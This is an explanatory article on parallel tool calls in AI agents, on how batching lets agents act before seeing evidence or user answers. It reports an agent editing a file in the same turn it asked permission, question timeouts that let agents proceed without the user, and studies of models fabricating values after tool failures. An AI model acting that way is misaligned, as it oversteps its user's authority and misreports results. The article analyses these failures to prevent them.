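# Acting before the evidence arrives in parallel tool-calling agents

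## How an agent calls tools, and what a batch of calls cannot know

An AI agent is a large language model that works in a loop, calling tools, reading what they return and deciding what to do next. On its own, a language model only produces text. Tools let it look things up (search the web, read a file, query a database) and change things (send an email, cancel a meeting). A consequential action is a call that changes something outside the conversation, rather than one that only reads.

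Many agents can issue several tool calls at once. This saves a lot of time, but the agent writes each call before reading the results of the others. An action can therefore be premature, meaning that the agent issues it before seeing the evidence for it.

### The loop

A tool call is a structured request: the name of a tool and a set of arguments. The model itself runs nothing. In Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, the arrangement is a contract. The developer specifies which operations exist and what inputs they take, the model picks one and fills in the arguments, and a program outside the model carries it out. That program is the harness. The loop runs like this:

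1. The harness sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools, with a description of each and the arguments it accepts.
2. The model writes a response. If it needs a tool, the response contains one or more calls, each with its own identifier, and the model stops writing there.
3. The harness runs the calls.
4. The harness adds the results to the conversation, each under the identifier of its call.
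5. The harness sends the whole conversation back, and the model writes again.

The loop ends when the model responds without calling a tool. OpenAI's *Function calling* and Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* describe nearly the same loop in different words. A turn is one response together with its calls and their results.

A failed call also returns a result. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the harness returns the error message with a flag marking it as an error, and the model can then try again or tell the user what went wrong. During a task, the model gets new information about the world only from what the harness puts into its context (the text and images available to it when it writes). Until a call's result is added to the context, the model's only information about that call is its own request.

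### The batch

Two or more calls in the same turn form a batch. Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *W&D*, a study of agents that research questions on the web, set out the loop in symbols that make the limitation easy to see. In a shortened form of their notation, let $H_{t-1}$ be the history before turn $t$: the user's request, followed by the reasoning, calls and results of every earlier turn. From it the model $f$ produces its reasoning $R_t$ and a batch of $m$ calls:

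$$\big(R_t,\ A_t^{(1)}, \dots, A_t^{(m)}\big) = f(H_{t-1}).$$

The model chooses every argument of every call in turn $t$'s batch using the history $H_{t-1}$, which does not contain the results of turn $t$. It writes the calls one after another, so the text of the first call is in its context while it writes the second. It can therefore base the second call on a guess about what the first will return, and nothing in the format shows that it did so.

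Suppose a user tells an office agent, "If room 4 is free at three, cancel our booking of room 2 and take room 4." The agent sends three calls together, to check room 4, cancel room 2 and book room 4. It can send them all without waiting for the check because the user's sentence supplies every argument. But another team has room 4 at three, so the check returns "occupied" and the booking fails with an error, because the system refuses double bookings. The cancellation still succeeds, because the booking of room 2 was valid and nothing in the system ties it to room 4, so the user is left without a room.

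In the next turn, the model reads all three results and can try to book room 2 again, which works if nobody has taken it since. If the action had been sending an email, the model could not have reversed it. The mistake was in handling the word "if", which made the decision to cancel depend on the result of the check, even though the cancellation itself needed no value from the check and no change made by it.

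Running the calls strictly in the order written would not have helped. The check returned a valid answer, so a harness that stops only at errors would have gone on to the cancellation. If the model had put the booking before the cancellation, the same harness would have stopped when the booking failed and left room 2 alone. Running calls in order therefore protects the user only when the model happens to put the call that fails before the one that does the harm.

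### What developers can assume about order

Anthropic has changed its guidance on this. In an earlier version of *Parallel tool use*, with examples for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic told developers that calls in a single turn are unordered. A harness could run them at the same time or in any sequence, and Claude would not assume that one had finished before another. Dependent calls belonged in separate turns. Anthropic added that Claude might occasionally batch calls that turn out to depend on each other, such as creating a resource and updating it. It advised developers to run them all anyway. If one failed because a prerequisite was missing, the harness should return the error, and Claude would recognise the dependency and send the call again. Anthropic advised against switching to running calls one at a time, saying that this adds delay and hides the problem.

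That recipe works for calls that fail visibly and do no harm. Anthropic's example is trying to read a file that does not exist yet, which wastes one call. But the cancellation of room 2 raises no error, and it has already taken effect by the time the model could recognise the dependency.

The current version of *Parallel tool use*, with examples for Claude Opus 5.5, is more cautious. Anthropic now tells developers that they decide the order in which calls run. It suggests that independent, read-only calls are usually safe to run in parallel, while tools with side effects, shared state or ordering requirements may work better in sequence. It also now accepts stopping at the first failure and returning a short "not executed" error for each call that the harness skips.

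Both versions suggest that developers add this line to the model's standing instructions: "Only batch tool calls that are independent of each other." Both also offer a prompt that instead tells the model to "err on the side of maximizing parallel tool calls". That prompt covers only independent operations, and its examples are all reads (three files, some directory listings), but the model has to judge which operations are independent. According to Anthropic, Claude learns to avoid parallel calls when a harness returns each tool result in a separate message.

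Anthropic and OpenAI also let developers switch batching off with a setting that limits the model to one call per response. If an agent under that limit starts with the check, it will have read "occupied" before it writes anything else. But it could still start with the cancellation, so the setting prevents only some premature actions.

Anthropic makes an exception for agents that operate a desktop with mouse and keyboard. A typical batch in Anthropic's *Computer use tool* is a click, some typing and a screenshot. These calls depend on each other because the text goes into whatever the click selected, so the harness must run them in order and stop at the first failure. The model still writes the typing call before it can see where the click landed. A click on the wrong field may well return success, and the text then goes into that field. Anthropic also tells developers who want a human to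 confirm consequential actions to put that check before each call, because a batch can complete a multistep action within one turn.

Guidance across providers is less clear. *Concurrency without Model Changes* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) found that some providers encourage developers to run calls concurrently without specifying what should happen when part of a batch fails, or when the outcome depends on which call finishes first (a race condition). Others only imply, through their example code, that calls run in the order written. Much like Anthropic's current guidance, the survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes parallel reads as relatively safe, while parallel writes risk races and leave the system inconsistent when only some take effect.

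### What batching saves

The case for batching is mostly about time. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TomasuLLM*, a system for speeding up coding agents, approximate the duration of a task as

$$T_{\text{loop}} = \sum_i \left( T_{\text{llm}}(i) + \max_{a \in B_i} T_{\text{tool}}(a) \right),$$

where $B_i$ is the set of calls in turn $i$. Each turn costs the model's own time plus the time of the slowest call, provided the harness runs the calls concurrently.

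Say the model needs 4 seconds per response and three lookups take 2, 3 and 6 seconds. With one call per turn the total is (4 + 2) + (4 + 3) + (4 + 6) = 23 seconds. As a batch it is 4 + 6 = 10. Of the 13 seconds saved, 8 come from running the model once instead of three times, and only 5 from overlapping the tools. A harness that runs the batch in sequence therefore still finishes in 4 + 11 = 15 seconds. (With slow tools the balance tips the other way, and overlap accounts for most of the saving.)

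For the room booking, assume that each call takes 1 second. The batch takes 5 seconds and three separate turns would take 15, so if room 4 had been free, using separate turns would have made the user wait 10 seconds longer. Because the room was occupied, the agent would have made the check, read "occupied" and stopped calling tools after the same 5 seconds.

Lin and colleagues measured the savings on real tasks. Their agents could search the web, extract information from pages and, on one of the three test sets, run Python code. Before each response, the harness inserted a message specifying how many calls the model should make. The main comparison used the first 100 questions of BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long searches, with a limit of 100 turns.

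| | One call per turn | Three calls per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66% | 68% |
| Average turns | 45.7 | 23.8 |
| Average time per task | 1,522.6 s | 904.2 s |
| Cost of 100 tasks | $102.50 | $65.70 |

The gain in accuracy amounts to two questions, too few to mean much, but the savings of 41% in time and 36% in cost are substantial. The averages also fit the time formula, since a turn took about 33 seconds with one call and about 38 with three. The batching agents finished sooner even though they made more calls in total, roughly 70 per task compared with 45.

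More calls per turn did not always improve accuracy. With a limit of 10 turns, accuracy rose steadily with batch size, from 44% with one call to 56% with eight. With a limit of 100 turns, it peaked at 68% with two or three calls and was 60% with five and 63% with eight. The best result, 74%, came from a schedule of three calls per turn up to turn 25, two up to turn 50 and one after that. A constant three calls per turn reached 68%. This gap is weak evidence for going broad early and narrowing later, because the two schedules are identical for the first 25 turns and the runs averaged 23.5 turns. Chance may explain a good part of the gap.

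Lin and colleagues also read through individual runs to see why batching might improve answers. In one run, the tool that extracts text from web pages failed to read a document on university tuition and returned a made-up figure. The agent that made one call per turn accepted it. The batching agent had asked several times in slightly different ways, got conflicting figures, and searched again. Redundant calls can therefore be a way to check evidence, and batching is not in itself careless.

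But every tool in the study only gathers information. A search based on a wrong guess wastes a little money, and the agent ignores the result. The study therefore supports batching read-only calls, but it doesn't show what happens when a batch contains a cancellation.

Agents batch heavily in tasks that end in such actions, though coding agents rarely do. In *E-Bench* (2026), 11 models attempted 323 tasks in simulated versions of a game platform, a music service and a meeting tool. The tasks required them to find hidden information and then change records. They averaged about 60 calls in 15 turns, or four per turn. Across the 33 pairings of model and product, success rose with the number of calls (a correlation of 0.57), and *E-Bench* interprets a low count as often a sign of premature action rather than efficiency. This is plausible, but the correlation does not show which agents acted too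 soon.

### Other ways for a call to run early

In a batch, the model writes all its calls and then waits for the results. Two other techniques also let work start before an earlier result arrives, but they differ in where the guessing happens.

The model can continue while a result is pending. Feng and colleagues built a harness that immediately answers every call with a placeholder. The model keeps writing and can even use the placeholder as an argument in its next call, which the harness holds back until the real value exists. This handles missing values, but it would not have prevented the cancellation of room 2, because the cancellation uses no value from the check. The harness could make the cancellation wait for the check to finish, but would then run it whatever the result was. Voice assistants use a looser form of the same idea. In Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with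 Gemini Live API*, calls run in the background by default, so the model can keep talking to the user while another program looks up flight prices.

The harness can also run calls that the model has not asked for. In the system that Yu and colleagues built, a separate predictor guesses the agent's next call while the current one is still running. The harness runs this speculative call in an isolated copy of the workspace and uses the result only if the main model then asks for the same call and the files the call read have not changed. If the guess is wrong, the harness discards the copy and some computing time is wasted. This works only if the call's effects stay inside the copy, so the harness blocks any it cannot contain, such as messages sent over a network.

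## When one call depends on the result of another

The agent that cancelled room 2 too early knew every argument of the call, and the call ran without an error. It only lacked a good reason to make the call. If an agent plans call A and then call B, B can depend on A in three ways:

- Value dependence: B needs an argument that only A's result can supply.
- State dependence: B works properly only after A has changed something.
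- Control dependence: whether the agent should make B at all hangs on A's result, even if the agent already knows B's arguments.

Feng and colleagues describe nearly the same set: data dependence, state dependence, and cases where the model must see one result before it writes the next call. Not every system tracks control dependence. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, links two calls only if one needs the other's output or a change the other makes.

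### Three examples and a test

In the room booking, the cancellation and the new booking both have a control dependence on the check, because the user wanted neither if room 4 was occupied. Neither has a value dependence, because the user named both rooms. If the user had said "find a free room at three and book it", the room number would have had to come from the check. If the office allowed each team only one room at a time, the new booking would also have a state dependence on the cancellation.

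The cancellation also has a control dependence on the booking. Another team could take room 4 just after the check returns "free", and the user would again end up without a room. A careful agent books room 4, reads the confirmation, and only then cancels room 2. The user's sentence doesn't mention this dependence, so the agent has to infer it from what the user wants, which is a room at three. (Under the one-room rule no order is safe, and the agent would need a single operation that moves the booking.)

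Suppose a user tells a coding agent to delete an old style sheet "if nothing uses it". The agent knows the file's path, and the deletion works whether or not a search has run, so the deletion has only a control dependence on the search. The agent needs to read the search result before deleting the file, but that may not be enough. This case is harder than the room example because someone has to interpret the result. A match might be a real use or just an old comment. An empty result doesn't prove that the file is unused, because a program can assemble a file name while it runs, and another project might load the file.

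In the last example, a user asks the agent to run the tests and email the team that they pass. The agent starts the tests and, in the same batch, sends an email that reads "tests pass". The email has a control dependence on the test run because it should be sent only if the tests pass. If the user had asked the agent to email the result, pass or fail, the email would have had a value dependence instead, because its content would have to come from the run. In both cases, the agent can write the email before the tests finish, and the mail tool will accept it.

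In all of these cases, A and B can share a batch only if no possible result of A could change whether, or how, the agent should make B. More formally, let $b(r)$ be the call the agent should make after reading result $r$, where "no call" is one of the options. Then $b(r)$ must be the same for every $r$ that A could return. For the room, $b(\text{free})$ is a cancellation and $b(\text{occupied})$ is no call, so the cancellation has to wait. Errors count as possible results, so this test also covers state dependence. For example, if creating a record fails, there is no point in updating it. Two weather lookups for different cities pass the test.

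Even when a pair passes, the order can matter to the harness. If A reads an account balance and B makes a fixed deposit, no balance would change the deposit, but A returns a different number if B runs first. (Processor designers call ordering conflicts of this sort hazards.)

The test is too strict if taken literally. A search for a restaurant's opening hours could reveal that the restaurant has burned down, which would change nearly all the agent's other plans for the evening. In practice the agent has to judge how likely such a result is and how much harm acting without it would do.

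### Loud and silent failures

What happens when an agent ignores a dependence differs by kind.

| Dependence | What the agent lacks | What it sends | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | An argument | A call with an invented argument | An error if the tool can check the argument, otherwise a wrong success |
| State | A change that has not happened yet | A correct call, too early | Usually an error |
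| Control | A decision | A valid call that it perhaps should not make | A wrong success |

If an agent tries to cancel a meeting before its search has returned the meeting's identifier, it has to make one up. Most invented identifiers match nothing, so the tool returns an error. But if the agent emails "tests pass" before the tests have finished, the mail tool can't check whether the claim is true, and the result looks like success even if the tests fail.

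A call that runs before the state it needs exists usually causes an obvious error, as when an agent updates a record that hasn't been created yet. But if an agent fixes a bug and runs the tests in the same batch, the harness may run the tests first and return valid results for the old code, with no error to show that they ran too early.

If an agent makes a call before seeing the result that should have determined whether to make it, the tool nearly always returns no error, because the arguments are correct and the state the call needs is in place.

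The difference matters because agents are much better at reacting to errors than to wrong results. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 multistep tasks and injected one fault into the tools partway through. A loud fault was a timeout, a tool that had disappeared, or a renamed parameter. With a silent fault, the call succeeded but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent or a list missing an item. A separate model then judged from the agent's next words whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

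Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with a loud fault and 58.8% of trials with a silent one. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no fault, so the 58.8% overstates how often they caught the wrong value. Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same family. Telling agents to check each result did not change how often they detected faults.

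Kraishan told the agents to make one call at a time, so the study covers how agents read results, not how they batch calls. The models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, were also well behind the best of late 2026. The injected fault changed only the value that the agent read, and the underlying records stayed correct. When an agent cancels a booking too early, however, the message "cancelled" is accurate and the booking is gone from the system, so even an agent that notices at once still has to try to get the room back.

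There is also evidence that models fill in missing values. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced a model to call a tool that never returned a usable value, then examined what the model told the user. They counted an answer as dishonest if it asserted a value that the result could not support or blamed an invented restriction. With the main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a prompt like those that companies deploy, 14.1% of answers were dishonest. Dishonest answers were most common when the result contained something in place of the correct value. The rate was 45.3% when the status was "ok" but a redaction mark replaced the value, and 23.3% when the value was corrupted. It fell to 3.5% when the result broke off before the value, and to zero when the tool returned an error status.

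Adding one sentence that required the model to declare the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED" before answering cut the overall rate to 0.87%. The reminder in Kraishan's study didn't help, but it was a different instruction. Sethi and colleagues think their sentence worked because it named a state the model could report instead of an answer. The problem may well be worse in a batch, since the format has no such state. If a tool requires a meeting identifier, the model has to write something in that field or leave out the call.

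Anthropic's earlier advice was to run every call in a batch, return the natural error if one fails, and let Claude send that call again. This is reasonable when a failed call returns an error, and the 91.3% figure supports it. But a wrong cancellation returns no error, and the agent needs to reverse the call, not repeat it. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, makes the general point that a successful tool call does not show that the agent has done the task correctly.

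Developers can change the tools so that some silent failures produce errors. Suppose the cancellation tool required the confirmation number of the replacement booking. The agent could not know that number before the booking succeeded, and an invented one would produce an error. This turns a control dependence into a value dependence that the tool can check. Similarly, a tool that emails test reports could take the identifier of a finished run and fill in the result itself, instead of relying on the agent to write "tests pass".

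### Ways to write a value dependence into a batch

When one call needs a value that another returns, the model can sometimes issue both in the same turn. It leaves a marker where the missing argument belongs, and the harness replaces the marker with the value when it arrives.

*An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023) describes LLMCompiler, an early system of this kind built around the time OpenAI first offered parallel calls. To answer how much Microsoft's market value must grow to exceed Apple's, a planning model writes three tasks. Tasks 1 and 2 search for the two market values, and task 3 does the arithmetic with the placeholders `$1` and `$2`. A simple program runs the searches together, replaces the placeholders with the figures, and starts task 3. LLMCompiler was up to 3.7 times faster and up to 6.7 times cheaper than an agent that made one call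 at a time and reasoned about each result.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, implement the same idea in the ordinary tool-call format. In their simulated office, a call can refer to an earlier call in the same turn and select a field from its result, such as the identifier of the first event found, but the reference cannot compute anything. Developers also declare which resources each tool reads and writes, and the harness uses these declarations to keep conflicting calls in order, which handles many state dependences. A small model trained on the notation needed 41% fewer turns with tool calls than when it made one call per turn, with about the same success. Before training, the model never used a reference.

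Futures, the placeholders that Feng and colleagues use, go further because they work across turns. If the model needs to see a value, it calls a function that waits for it. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in open-source software, futures made a coding agent 1.4 times as fast, while its success rate stayed at 79%. Here too, developers can label what each tool reads and writes. The harness treats an unlabelled tool as reading and writing everything, so it runs that tool in order.

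None of these notations settles control dependence. The cancellation of room 2 has no argument for a placeholder to fill, and read and write labels can delay it but not make it conditional. Feng and colleagues do cancel any call that depends on a failed one. That doesn't help either, because a check that returns "occupied" has not failed. (With the redesigned cancellation tool it would help. The booking would fail, no confirmation number would exist, and the harness would drop the cancellation.)

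A reference to another call's result can hide a decision. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel the budget meeting, and the agent batches a search with a call to cancel the first event found. If the calendar holds two budget meetings, the harness cancels whichever the search returns first, and nobody has checked that it is the right one. An agent that read the search result before cancelling would have seen both meetings and compared their dates or asked the user.

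Kim and colleagues recognised the problem in 2023 and compared it to branching in a computer program. For a simple if-else, they suggested writing out both paths in advance and choosing one when the result arrives. For anything more complex, they suggested sending the results back to the planner, which then writes new tasks.

An if-else is enough if a program can evaluate the condition. "Room 4 is free" is a field in the check's result and "the tests pass" is an exit code, so an agent that writes code for its actions could put either condition in a program and save a turn. But to decide that nothing uses the file, the model has to read the matches and judge which of them count, so the deletion belongs in a later turn.

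For the same reason, one recommendation by Feng and colleagues needs care. They consider futures ideal for slow "write-only" actions, such as booking tickets and sending emails. The model rarely needs the output of such an action to continue working, but whether it should book or send at all often depends on earlier results, and mistakes here are serious.

### When acting first pays

Waiting is not always right. Let $p$ be the chance that the result will favour the action, $G$ the gain from the action if it does, $L$ the loss from having acted if it does not (after undoing whatever the agent can undo), and $D$ the cost of waiting for the result. An agent that acts first can expect

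$$pG - (1-p)L,$$

while an agent that waits, and acts only if the result is favourable, can expect

$$pG - D.$$

The gain cancels out, so acting first is better only if

$$D > (1-p)L.$$

(This charges the cost of waiting in every case. In the room booking, the user waits longer only if room 4 turns out to be free. The left side is then $pD$, which makes acting first slightly harder to justify.)

Suppose the agent is 90% sure that room 4 is free, and that losing both rooms would cost the user 50 dollars in wasted time and rearranged plans. Then $(1-p)L$ is 0.1 × 50 = 5 dollars. With the timings assumed earlier, separate turns would take 10 seconds longer than the batch. If the user's time is worth 60 dollars an hour, that delay costs about 17 cents, so the agent should wait. It would have to be more than 99.7% sure to justify acting first. If the agent works in the background, waiting costs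 even less.

Being able to undo the action lowers $L$. Suppose the agent can recover room 2 four times out of five. The expected loss from a wrong cancellation then falls from 50 dollars to 10, and $(1-p)L$ falls to 1 dollar. But the agent first has to notice the mistake. If it notices only three times out of four, it recovers the room in 60% of cases, so $L$ is 20 dollars and $(1-p)L$ is 2 dollars, and waiting is still much cheaper.

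The answer changes when the action is easy to undo or waiting is expensive. If the agent is 90% confident that it should delete a file, and restoring the file from version control would take a dollar's worth of effort, the expected loss $(1-p)L$ is 10 cents and acting first is reasonable. For an example of expensive waiting, suppose a conference publishes its programme tomorrow, the fare goes up by 40 dollars tonight, and cancelling a ticket costs 30 dollars. A traveller who is 90% sure of speaking should buy now, since waiting adds 40 dollars to the fare and the expected cancellation cost is 3 dollars.

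The formula assumes the result settles the question. If a search finds 80% of a file's uses, waiting for it removes only 80% of the expected loss, so the agent should compare $D$ with $0.8(1-p)L$.

Small risks also add up over a batch. If an agent takes twenty independent actions and each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one error. At 50 dollars per error, the expected loss is 20 × 0.05 × 50 = 50 dollars. If the actions all rest on the same assumption, the chance of any error may be much lower, but they all fail when the assumption is wrong, and the expected loss is the same.

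Batching shortens the wait per action. The agent can send all twenty checks in one batch, read the results, and then send the actions that passed in a second batch, which adds one extra turn instead of twenty. For $n$ similar actions, the comparison is between $D$ and $n(1-p)L$, which here means a few seconds against 50 dollars. Even twenty separate waits of 10 seconds would cost the user only 3.33 dollars. Batching is therefore most useful for the checks, and it makes acting before their results arrive harder to justify.

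### Irreversible choices in economics

Economists worked out the same trade-off in the 1970s for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. The classic papers are Claude Henry's (1974) and Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) restates the model in its simplest form.

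An owner can preserve or develop a tract of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent, so building now also fixes the choice for later. The future benefits of preserving, $b_0$, and of developing, $b_1$, are uncertain now, but the owner will know them at the start of the second period. An owner who keeps the land open and decides then can expect $E[\max(b_0, b_1)]$ from that period. An owner who settles the later choice now, on the basis of averages, can expect only $\max(E[b_0], E[b_1])$. The difference is the option value:

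$$E[\max(b_0, b_1)] - \max(E[b_0], E[b_1]) \ \ge\ 0.$$

This value is never negative, because someone who knows the benefits can always do at least as well as someone who goes by the averages. It also doesn't depend on risk aversion. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, used the averages and so left it out.

For an agent, "preserve" means not acting, which is worth 0, and "develop" means acting, which is worth $G$ or $-L$. Take the same 90% and 50 dollars, and a gain of 20 dollars from getting the better room. An agent that reads the check first can expect 0.9 × 20 = 18 dollars. One that decides blind can expect 18 − 5 = 13. The option value is 5 dollars, which is exactly $(1-p)L$. So the rule for waiting amounts to comparing the cost of delay with the option value. (This holds when acting blind is at least better than never acting. If it isn't, the value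 of the check is the gain that the agent would otherwise have passed up.)

In the economic model, as Fisher stresses, postponing a decision has value only because the decision maker learns something by waiting. The OECD likewise defines this value, which it calls quasi-option value, as that of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. If a harness holds back the cancellation until the check is done but then runs it whatever the result, the user waits longer and gains nothing.

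The result is well supported for tool calls because an agent either sends a call or doesn't. According to *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002), the 1974 papers established that delay can be optimal for such all-or-nothing choices even when waiting has a cost. The later dispute was mostly about choices of degree, such as how much to invest, where some economists found that the prospect of learning could favour a larger commitment today. Narain and colleagues argue that these exceptions are rare. People also seem to follow the principle, at least in the laboratory. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found that subjects who expected more information later made less irreversible choices.

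Whether an action is irreversible depends more on its consequences than on its mechanics. Kovalenko and Redchych classify sending an email as irreversible, along with deleting data and paying money, because the recipients will have read it, even though in their simulation sending only adds a message to a mailbox. They classify moving a meeting as correctable.

### Calls that inform and calls that advance the task

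Waiting works only if the agent makes the calls that produce the evidence. Cognitive scientists call actions of this kind epistemic. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, studied people playing Tetris, a video game in which the player fits falling shapes together under time pressure. Good players rotated pieces more often than they needed to, and sometimes moved a piece to one side and back again, which suggests that not every move served only to put the piece in place.

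Kirsh and Maglio distinguished pragmatic actions, which bring a player physically closer to the goal, from epistemic actions, which uncover information that is hidden or hard to work out in the head. One of their everyday examples of an epistemic action is scouting unfamiliar terrain before deciding where to camp. A planner that counted only physical progress would leave out the scouting as wasted effort. An agent judged only by how few calls it makes has a similar reason to skip the check on room 4.

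*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) applies the distinction to language model agents. It suggests that before acting, an agent should compare the available epistemic actions by how much each would improve the coming decision, minus its cost. "Commit now" is one of the options, with a cost of zero. A single check that settles the matter improves the decision by $(1-p)L$ and costs $D$, which gives the same rule as before.

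The same call can be both epistemic and pragmatic, so the distinction doesn't match the one between read-only tools and the rest. Booking room 4 changes the calendar, and it is also the most reliable way to find out whether the room is free, because nobody can take the room between a separate check and the booking. The agent can cancel the booking if the user changes plans. So an agent can sometimes get its evidence by taking the reversible action first. Deleting a file to see what breaks is a riskier version of the same idea, and it makes sense only in a copy of the project.

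### The trouble with estimating p

The formula depends on $p$, which agents rarely know. Liu and colleagues leave open how an agent should estimate the value of more evidence, or check its estimate afterwards. The agents that Kraishan tested missed many visible wrong values and saw problems where there were none. Predicting a result that has not arrived yet is presumably no easier. An agent that acts first whenever it feels 99% sure will also tend to be right less than 99% of the time in those cases, because this rule selects for cases in which it is overconfident.

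The objection matters less when a wrong action could lose a lot of money, because the agent doesn't need a precise estimate of $p$. Acting first is worthwhile only if $p$ is above $1 - D/L$. If waiting costs 17 cents, that threshold is 99.7% for a loss of 50 dollars and 99.997% for a loss of 5,000. An agent can seldom justify that much confidence in a result it has not read, so it should wait whenever the result is relevant to the action. Developers can build this in by labelling tools that have irreversible effects, as Kovalenko and Redchych do, and holding calls to those tools for a separate turn. If the calls were in fact independent, the user loses a few seconds.

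The objection has more force when mistakes cost little. For a loss of 2 dollars the threshold is about 92%, so an agent would have to tell an 85% chance from a 95% chance to choose correctly. A wrong choice costs only about ten cents on average, which matters only over thousands of runs. A developer with that many runs can use the logs to count how often the check favoured the action. This measured average can replace the agent's guess, but it is a poor guide to the unusual request in which the user had a particular reason to write "if".

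## Acting before the user has answered

Sometimes the evidence an agent lacks is the user's answer. Suppose room 4 is free but has no projector, and the agent asks, "Do you still want to switch?" The cancellation of room 2 now has a control dependence on the reply, just as it had on the check. But a calendar check takes a second, while a user may need a minute to think or may be asleep until morning. The user may also never answer, so the developer has to decide what the agent does if no reply comes.

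An agent can get ahead of the reply because the model asks and acts in the same message, or because the harness stops waiting.

### Asking and acting in one message

A user of Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent, reported a case of this in *Agent EXECUTING TOOL CALLS within the same turn as permission requests*. The agent, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, proposed a change to a source file and asked for permission to make it. Its visible reasoning contained the words "Awaiting User Confirmation". But the same turn contained a call to edit the file, and the editor ran that call while the user was still reading the proposal.

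This can happen because a harness runs the tool calls in a response regardless of the surrounding text. The question and the note about waiting were ordinary text, so they didn't stop the edit. To wait, the model had to end its response without a tool call. The edit needed no value from the user, so it could succeed without an answer.

When the user complained, the model replied that it had written an explanation, then a code proposal, and then added the edit to the same message when it should have stopped. That order of events is credible because the user could check it against the transcript. The reply is weak evidence of why the model added the edit, since the model wrote it afterwards, to an alarmed user, and may have no access to whatever produced the call. This is also one user's report of one edit, so it doesn't show how common the failure is.

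The user asked Google either to interrupt the model whenever it queues a tool call, or to make the "awaiting" state end the turn before any tool runs. The first fix would also interrupt harmless calls, such as reading a file. The second would require the harness to recognise a question in free text, which is hard when it is phrased as a statement, such as "I'd replace this method, unless you'd rather keep it".

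Several coding agents give the model a tool for asking questions instead. The harness can then detect an open question, because the call has no result yet. But the harness also controls how long the question stays open.

### Claude Code's 60-second timeout

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a tool of this kind called AskUserQuestion, which shows the user up to four multiple-choice questions at a time. Version 2.1.198, released on 1 July 2026, introduced a 60-second limit on how long the harness waits for an answer.

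The details come from nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK*, an opinion article summarising developer Olaf Alders's analysis of the program's code. After a minute without a response, the tool sent the model a message that the user might be away, with the instruction "Proceed using your best judgment based on the context so far." A countdown was visible only for the last 20 seconds. If the user had answered some of the questions before stepping away, the harness submitted those answers and the model guessed the rest.

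Anthropic's release notes for the version, *v2.1.198*, did not mention the timeout. They did list a similar change, which has background agents publish finished code as a draft for review "instead of stopping to ask". Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026), an independent comparison of the software packages, supports dating the timeout to that version, where it found new settings for countdowns and timeouts when the user is "AFK" (away from keyboard).

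According to nocode.tech, a user filed a complaint on 2 July that later received 384 thumbs-up. Anthropic changed the default on 3 July in version 2.1.200, according to its Claude Code changelog (2026) and Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026). Anthropic's release notes for that version state that question dialogs "no longer auto-continue by default" and that users can opt into a timeout. The timeout was therefore the default for about two days, although users who did not update had it for longer. On 9 July, the blog post *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) reported that Claude Code had answered its own questions three times that day, presumably in an older version.

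Users can now set the timeout to 60 seconds, 5 minutes, 10 minutes or "never", the default. Tsukuboshi (2026) points out in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* that the harness reads the value only from a user's personal settings, so a shared project can't impose a timeout on everyone who works on it.

Tsukuboshi also gives a different account of the timeout, in which the harness adopts whichever option is selected in the dialog when time runs out. If the harness tells the model that nobody answered, the model can choose cautiously and flag the guess in its final report, but if the harness passes on a preselected option as the answer, the model can't distinguish it from a real choice.

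The developer responsible, who posts on the forum Hacker News as Thariq, explained there that users had reported questions unexpectedly blocking long jobs, and that people inside Anthropic had liked the timeout. Thariq apologised and agreed that the timeout should have been optional and listed in the changelog. Thariq had not intended the question tool as a "safety gate" but accepted that some users had come to treat it as one.

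The timer never applied to permission prompts, the separate dialogs in which a user approves a command or an edit. But according to nocode.tech, many teams turn those prompts off or approve commands such as deployment in advance. For those teams, a question like "staging or production?" might be a person's last chance to stop the agent.

Another commenter in the Hacker News discussion argued that nobody should rely on the model choosing to ask, and that limits on an agent have to come from outside it. That is right, since the model might never have asked, but it is no reason to discard the user's answer once the model has asked.

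OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar timer. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026), a guide from the software company Aident, traces it to an optional field in the call that asks the question, so the model sets how long the user has to answer. A request for a setting to turn the timer off was still open on 31 July. Mercer suggests instructing the model to omit the field and, because it may not comply, adding a small program that deletes the field before the question appears.

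### Skips that no user chose

In Cursor, another code editor with an agent, questions expired by accident. *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* (Baillie, 2026) reports that the question tool sometimes returned "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have" when the user had done nothing. Baillie left eight sets of questions unanswered, and all eight came back as skipped after 18 minutes to 3 hours 17 minutes. An earlier skip message had arrived after only 44 seconds. In one case, the message reached the agent while Baillie was typing an answer.

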